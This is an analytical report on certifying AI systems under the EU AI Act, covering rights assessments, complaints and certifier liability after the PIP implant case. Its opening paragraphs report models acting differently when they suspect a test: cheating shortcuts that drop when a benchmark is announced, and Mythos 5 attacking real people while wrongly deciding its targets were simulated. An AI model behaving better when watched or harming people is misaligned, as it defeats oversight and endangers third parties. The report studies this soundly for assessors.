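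There is some evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). The result is from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

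Anthropic's own audits also suggest this, but they don't establish how large the effect is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's automated reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. It criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

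An assessor can't assume that models behave better in tests than in use. During a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An assessor therefore can't excuse an attack because the model thought it was in a test, and the researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure anyway.

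Suppose an assessor runs 300 tests and finds no failures, but the model suspected it was being tested in 96% of them. If the assessor disregards those tests, 12 remain, and a certificate based on 12 tests can exclude only failure rates above about 22%. Disregarding the other 288 is too pessimistic if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but the assessor needs evidence that it does.

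The problem matters much more for some claims than for others. A model that suspects a test probably summarises a contract about as well as usual, so a certificate for the quality of its summaries may be almost as reliable. A claim that an AI agent never exceeds its permissions is harder to certify. Assessors can make tests more realistic by replaying records of actual use, and a company can have a second AI system monitor the first while it is in use. But AISI also reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, so monitoring is not a complete substitute for better tests.

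### Why a product threshold cannot settle rights

An assessor can measure much of what matters for physical safety. Smuha and Yeung point out that people can observe and measure the risks from chemicals or machinery, whereas fundamental rights are "political constructs" whose application depends on the particular right and the local context. Under CENELEC's rules, a harmonised standard must contain "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". Smuha and Yeung seriously doubt that anyone can translate rights into such requirements while staying faithful to how courts have interpreted them. They add that most experts on the standards committees are engineers and computer scientists, who rarely know how a court decides whether an interference with a right is justified.

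A certificate for the ranking software can't establish whether an employer's use of it is discriminatory, because that depends on the job. Under EU law, a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is discriminatory unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Suppose the software gives extra points to applicants who can work nights, and this disadvantages women because more of them care for young children. A hospital that needs night nurses can probably justify the practice, but an office that closes at five can't. Both employers use the same software with the same certificate and the same impact ratios, so lowering the permitted difference between men and women wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

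Privacy depends just as much on the deployer. The stadium firm can build in a function that deletes faces after each match, and a notified body can test it. But the club may be able to change the settings, keep the images for a year or use them to see who visits the expensive bars. Whether the club may scan everyone depends partly on how much violence there has been at the stadium and whether checking tickets against a list of names would work as well. Courts weigh the spectators' privacy against the club's reasons, and can reach different conclusions for two stadiums in the same city.

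Better technology may not fix a lack of due process, which includes fair procedures and a chance to contest a decision. If a sports club has banned someone by mistake, a system that identifies banned people perfectly will stop that person at every match. The person needs a reason for the ban and somebody with the authority to lift it, and the software provides neither.

According to recital 93 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, risks can come from how people use an AI system as well as from its design, so deployers play a critical role in protecting fundamental rights.

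A product assessment can still matter for rights, mainly by ruling systems out. If the software can't delete images, or wrongly flags members of one group far more often than others, most clubs would struggle to use it lawfully. A serious failure is therefore stronger evidence about rights than a pass. Deployers may also be able to check for bias themselves. In 2026, EU lawmakers extended to deployers the permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, where this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The club could use this permission to find out which groups get the most false alerts, but the new article doesn't require it to.

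### The deployer's assessment of rights

The AI Act requires some deployers to assess separately what a product certificate leaves out. Under *Article 27*, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure. The duty applies to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to assess and price life and health insurance.

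A public hospital that buys the ranking software would have to carry out this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. A commercial football club probably wouldn't either, unless running the stadium counted as a public service. So the assessment isn't required in many of the cases where the deployer's choices matter most, although data protection law may require a different one.

The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. It must also describe human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The hospital would explain here why night work should count and who looks at low-ranked applications. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

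Nobody has to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has carried out. This saves work when twenty hospitals recruit nurses in much the same way, but it could also let the provider analyse how its own customers treat people.

Lawmakers made the assessment easier in 2026. A deployer may now refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it where the two overlap, and the template that the AI Office has to develop must allow for this where relevant. This sensibly avoids describing the same database twice, but deployers could also end up reusing the analysis where the questions differ. Showing that applicants' data are secure, for example, does not show that the ranking is fair. Smuha and Yeung had already worried that the Act's plan for an automated tool would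 turn the exercise into box-ticking. Much will depend on whether the template requires information about the particular job or ward, or merely confirmation that the deployer has considered discrimination.

### Explanations, complaints and access to documents

A woman whom the hospital rejects can challenge the decision in several ways. If she considers the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the hospital under Article 86 for a clear and meaningful explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital might explain that it interviewed the top thirty applicants and that she ranked lower because she couldn't work nights. She could then argue that the job didn't require night work.

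Under Article 85, she, a trade union or a women's organisation could also complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require an investigation. The AI Office may investigate after a complaint about a system it supervises. If a national authority passes on a well-founded suspicion, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, but an individual complainant has no such guarantee.

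Her best evidence may come from a third body, a public authority that enforces fundamental rights. Article 77 gives such authorities, including equality bodies with enforcement powers, access to documents kept under the Act if they need them for their work. An equality body could learn how the software performed for men and women in the provider's tests, which she could hardly discover from the explanation she receives.

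Under the 2026 amendments, a rights authority now requests the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay. This could help a small equality body that finds it hard to deal with a foreign software company, but it also makes the body dependent on how quickly another authority responds. According to the preamble, rights authorities keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. If the documents aren't enough to establish a breach of rights law, the rights authority can still ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system.

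These rights are useful only to people who know that a system was involved. The Act requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that an employer that fails to inform people may never receive a complaint.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

Hardly anyone represents the people affected by an AI system during its conformity assessment. The provider can appeal if a certificate is refused, but Annex VII gives third parties no right to be heard. Under internal control, the assessment doesn't even involve a notified body. The provider must consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it can do this without consulting any of them.

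Article 27 does little to fill the gap. According to the preamble, deployers could involve representatives of affected groups in their assessment where appropriate, but the article doesn't require it. Employers must inform their workers' representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. That gives employees a limited voice, but job applicants have no such representatives.

A notified body could ask affected people anyway. A supporters' association might explain that many fans at this ground cover their faces with scarves in winter, or that children often attend with an adult who isn't their parent. Such details would improve the tests, and the notified body could learn them without showing the association any trade secrets. The notified body would have to remain free to disagree, since an association can exaggerate or speak for only some fans. Asking might prevent an assessor from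 overlooking a whole type of error, though it wouldn't turn the certificate into a judgment about affected people's rights.

### What the records are worth later

Despite these objections, the AI Act's requirements are useful. Without them, the stadium firm might never have tested group D separately, and nobody could have proved the higher error rate afterwards. Article 11 requires documentation that gives authorities and notified bodies the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". If a member of group D sues or complains in 2030, a court or authority can compare the firm's test results with what happened at the gates. Records made before a dispute are also harder to tailor to it than explanations the firm writes afterwards.

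On this view, a certificate's main value lies in the work a provider does to get it, so it matters less that the certificate can't guarantee safety or settle rights. The provider has to decide what the system is for, write down how it tested it and plan how to monitor it, all of which gives later critics something definite to challenge. If the provider promised in its documentation that a steward would check every alert, and the club has one steward for eight gates, critics can much more easily show what went wrong.

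The reply supports the legal requirements more strongly than it supports the certificate. A provider that assesses itself also has to write the documentation, so the benefit comes from the Act whether or not an outside assessor issues a certificate. An outside assessor does check that the records are complete and honest, but its own report can be false, as many were in Gujarat, and could then mislead a court. Getting a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can produce useful records too, but Article 77 covers only documents that exist because of the Act.

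Some evidence suggests that outside checks keep unsafe products off the market. Smuha and Yeung cite Larson and Jordan's comparison of toy recalls in the United States, which requires third-party verification, and in the EU, where manufacturers can certify their own toys. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times as frequent in the EU. But recalls include only the dangerous toys that somebody finds, and some of the difference could be due to how hard authorities looked or what they counted as a recall. The finding also concerns hazards such as small parts that a child can swallow, which are much easier to test for than an unfair ranking by an AI system.

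The following table applies these limits to claims that a seller or deployer might make. It assumes that the certifier was competent and honest.

| Claim | Can a certificate bear it? | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 3 met the stated requirements when the certifier decided" | Yes, if it is a product certificate | The requirements and the scope |
| "The company has procedures for managing its AI" | Yes, if it is a management system certificate | Evidence about the product itself |
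| "The system fails in fewer than 1% of cases" | In part | At least 300 clean, independent tests on cases like those in use |
| "Today's version is as good as the certified one" | In part | A record of updates, and monitoring for drift |
| "The model behaves in use as it did in the tests" | In part | Records of actual use, and evidence that recognising a test makes no difference |
| "The system makes equally few errors for every group" | In part | Enough tests for each group, and results from the deployer |
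| "The system will never cause serious harm" | No | No amount of testing can establish this |
| "This club may scan its spectators" | No | The law, the club's reasons and the alternatives |
| "The hospital treated this applicant fairly" | No | The facts of her case, and someone with the power to correct the decision |

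## Who answers for the harm when a certified system causes it?

Some products that pass an assessment will still injure people. The victims can usually sue the manufacturer, but if it has gone bankrupt, they may turn to the certifier. European courts have examined such claims most thoroughly in a case about breast implants, under the kind of product law that the AI Act is modelled on.

### The PIP implants

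Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class for medical devices, TÜV also examined the design and certified it in March 2004. The approved design used a gel from the supplier Nusil.

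French criminal investigators established that PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, explain that PIP filled implants at random with either medical silicone or cheap industrial silicone. A woman could find out which kind she had only by having her implants removed. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Before each visit, PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid traces of the unapproved one.

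French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. About 300,000 women had received PIP implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017), while the reinsurer Gen Re puts the number of potential claimants at over 400,000. The French health ministry recommended removal as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

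PIP went into liquidation that month. Its insurer, Allianz, had capped cover at €3 million, about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Victims also sued surgeons, clinics and the French health agency, but TÜV was one of the few defendants that might be able to pay them all.

### What the Court of Justice decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body's duties were, and it answered in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*.

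The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out whether it did and, if need be, withdraw the certificate.

The Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. However, EU law did not give patients a right to compensation when a notified body failed in its duties, even though it required these bodies to have liability insurance. The Court left TÜV's liability for the national courts to decide under national law, although DW reported that TÜV was "not responsible".

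### One rule, two outcomes

The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. It found that her evidence did not show that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before her operation.

The Bundesgerichtshof was more open to a later claim by a health insurer, which sought €50,287 for operations on 26 women. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), the judges ruled out a claim based on the contract between TÜV and PIP, because PIP had signed it to get access to the market and not to protect patients. But they held that a notified body can be liable in tort, the law of wrongs outside contracts. They sent the case back to Nuremberg, where the lower court had not examined whether TÜV had breached its duties.

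French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the appeal courts in Aix and Paris both found TÜV at fault, in separate cases.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties. The main evidence was that in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel, yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its records but had not invented any purchases of Nusil gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004. The judges agreed that the mismatch was an obvious warning sign and justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud.

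A companion ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), also held TÜV's French subsidiary responsible. The subsidiary's auditors had played down the problems they found and grown closer to PIP.

The two countries applied the same EU rule, so the different outcomes probably owe a lot to the evidence. The German courts worked on the basis that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French courts had auditors' statements to criminal investigators, which showed that the auditors had checked the purchasing department.

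This rule has a weakness, because a certifier that must investigate only when it sees a warning sign will see fewer signs if it examines fewer records. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen add that certification is not designed to detect fraud and that announced visits alone are very unlikely to reveal it. To address this, EU lawmakers have since required notified bodies for medical devices to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, take samples, and check that it bought enough raw material for the number of products it made.

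### Who gets paid

The 2023 rulings did not settle the compensation. The Aix court had ordered TÜV to pay for harm from implants going back to April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it. The Cour de cassation therefore sent damages back to be decided by the appeal court in Lyon. In the other case, the Paris court had decided that TÜV had no reason to make an unannounced visit until September 2006. The Cour de cassation found that date too late, at least for one distributor's claim, because the 2004 purchases were already a warning.

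In February 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

French and German courts also differed on what counts as harm. The Cour de cassation accepted claims for anxiety, including from women outside the EU, because the CE marking inspires trust there too. The first German court to hear Schmitt's case had dismissed it, partly because she could not prove that her implants contained industrial silicone and because it did not regard the mere risk of a rupture as harm.

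People harmed by AI could have similar trouble proving their case. A patient may not know which version of a program assessed her, or whether that version had the fault.

### What a certificate changes under the AI Act

The stadium firm stays responsible for its system after certification, and neither the CE marking nor the presumption of conformity gives it immunity. If the firm has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, even while the certificate is valid.

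A market surveillance authority can overrule a certificate in practice. Article 79 lets it give a firm at most 15 working days to correct a system that is dangerous and breaks the rules, or to take it off the market. Article 82 covers systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. If the certified software locks a turnstile after each alert and a crowd builds up behind it, the authority could order the firm to change this without first showing that the certificate was wrong.

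If a certified system stops complying, the notified body must respond proportionately. For example, it may suspend the certificate while the firm repairs a fault, rather than withdraw the certificate at once. Withdrawal stops new sales that depend on the certificate, but it does not switch off the software at clubs that already have it. The firm or an authority has to do that. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure for all of a notified body's decisions, including those to issue a certificate, but does not specify who may appeal or whether a suspension stays in force during the appeal.

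The Act sets no minimum amount for the liability insurance that notified bodies need, though claims can be large. In the PIP case, TÜV would owe about €331 million if 20,000 women each received the average award of February 2023. A notified body that neglects its duties under the Act also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but that money would not go to the victims.

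*Schmitt* concerned an older law on medical devices, and no court has yet applied it to AI. The ruling would probably apply to AI too, since the AI Act also aims to protect health and safety and also obliges notified bodies to act when a system no longer complies. The AI equivalent of the missing gel might be a release log that lists nine versions of the software in a year when the firm has test reports for only two. An auditor who had seen both would have to investigate. But the Act does not require unannounced visits or a comparison of those two records, so its rules are closer to those that applied to PIP than to the ones that replaced them.

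### The new Product Liability Directive

Claims against manufacturers are about to become easier. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI and cloud software, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

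The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Safety law can help him prove the defect. Suppose hospital software gives a man with a heart attack low priority, and he suffers lasting injury. If he shows that the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, the court must presume that it was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The AI Act's accuracy requirement should count as such a safety requirement, but it does not apply to such systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

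Compliance helps the manufacturer much less. A court considers safety requirements when it decides whether a product is defective, but it can still find a certified product defective. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but following a voluntary standard would probably not qualify.

The directive also makes software defects easier to prove. If the man's claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he may only need to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce.

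The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Discrimination or invasion of privacy alone is not enough for a claim, so the directive would rarely help a rejected job applicant or a spectator whom stewards wrongly stopped. They would have to rely on other laws.

The directive allows victims to sue manufacturers, importers and, in some cases, distributors and online platforms, but not certifiers. As in the PIP case, a victim who sues a notified body must do so under national law and prove fault.

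In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that someone's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Whom a victim could sue

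The details vary by country, but the main possibilities are these:

| Defendant | Likely legal basis | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Product liability or fault | A defect or a breach of duty that caused the damage |
| Deployer | Fault, discrimination or data protection law | For example, that the club ignored the instructions for use |
| Notified body | Fault under national law | That it ignored a warning sign or skipped a required check, and that acting would have prevented the harm |
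| Consultancy | Its contract with the provider, or fault | Negligent advice and, for an outsider, that the consultancy owed them a duty of care |
| Accreditation body | Usually the rules on public authorities | That it should have stopped the certifier, under a rule that protects the claimant |
| State | State liability | A serious breach of a rule that gives the claimant rights, with a direct link to the damage |

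Claims are generally harder to win against organisations further removed from the product, because the claimant must show that several organisations failed in turn and that the last of them could have prevented the harm. Even a rule meant to protect people may not entitle them to damages. In an earlier banking case discussed by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, the Court of Justice held that EU rules protecting depositors did not let them sue the banks' supervisors.

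### Would more liability make certifiers careful?

The case for liability is that a certifier skips useful checks if other people bear the losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra test costs €20,000 and cuts the chance of a €10 million accident from 2% to 1%. The test prevents €100,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. If victims could recover the full amount from a careless certifier half the time, skipping the test would cost the certifier €50,000 on average, so it would run the test. If they succeeded only one time in ten, skipping it would cost €10,000 on average, and the certifier would save money by doing so.

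Prescrire, a French medical journal, considers the courts' role in the PIP affair fundamental to holding manufacturers and notified bodies to account. But victims waited 13 years after the fraud was discovered for France's highest court to confirm TÜV's breach, and the threat of a ruling that far off may have little effect on an auditor today. Insurance weakens the threat further, unless the insurer charges careless certifiers more.

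The usual objection to liability, that it would raise prices or drive certifiers out of the market, is much stronger against liability without fault than against the fault-based liability that French courts imposed on TÜV. In the example, a 1% chance of an accident remains even if the certifier does everything right. If it had to pay for every such accident, it would need to add €100,000 to its fee. If it paid only when at fault, and courts wrongly blamed careful certifiers one time in ten, the extra cost would be €10,000.

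Even liability limited to fault could deter small certifiers, because a single claim might bankrupt them and insurers have no record of AI claims on which to base prices. Other certifiers might accept only the safest clients, or demand more paperwork to protect themselves in court. The AI Act has so few notified bodies that losing any would be a serious problem. Lawmakers could cap damages and require certifiers to carry enough insurance to cover the cap, but victims of a very large failure would then not be paid in full.

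The PIP case cannot show whether liability makes certifiers more careful, because lawmakers also tightened the inspection rules. For AI, specifying which records an auditor must compare may be a better first step. It would make carelessness easier to prove, and a certifier that made the comparison would have a good defence.
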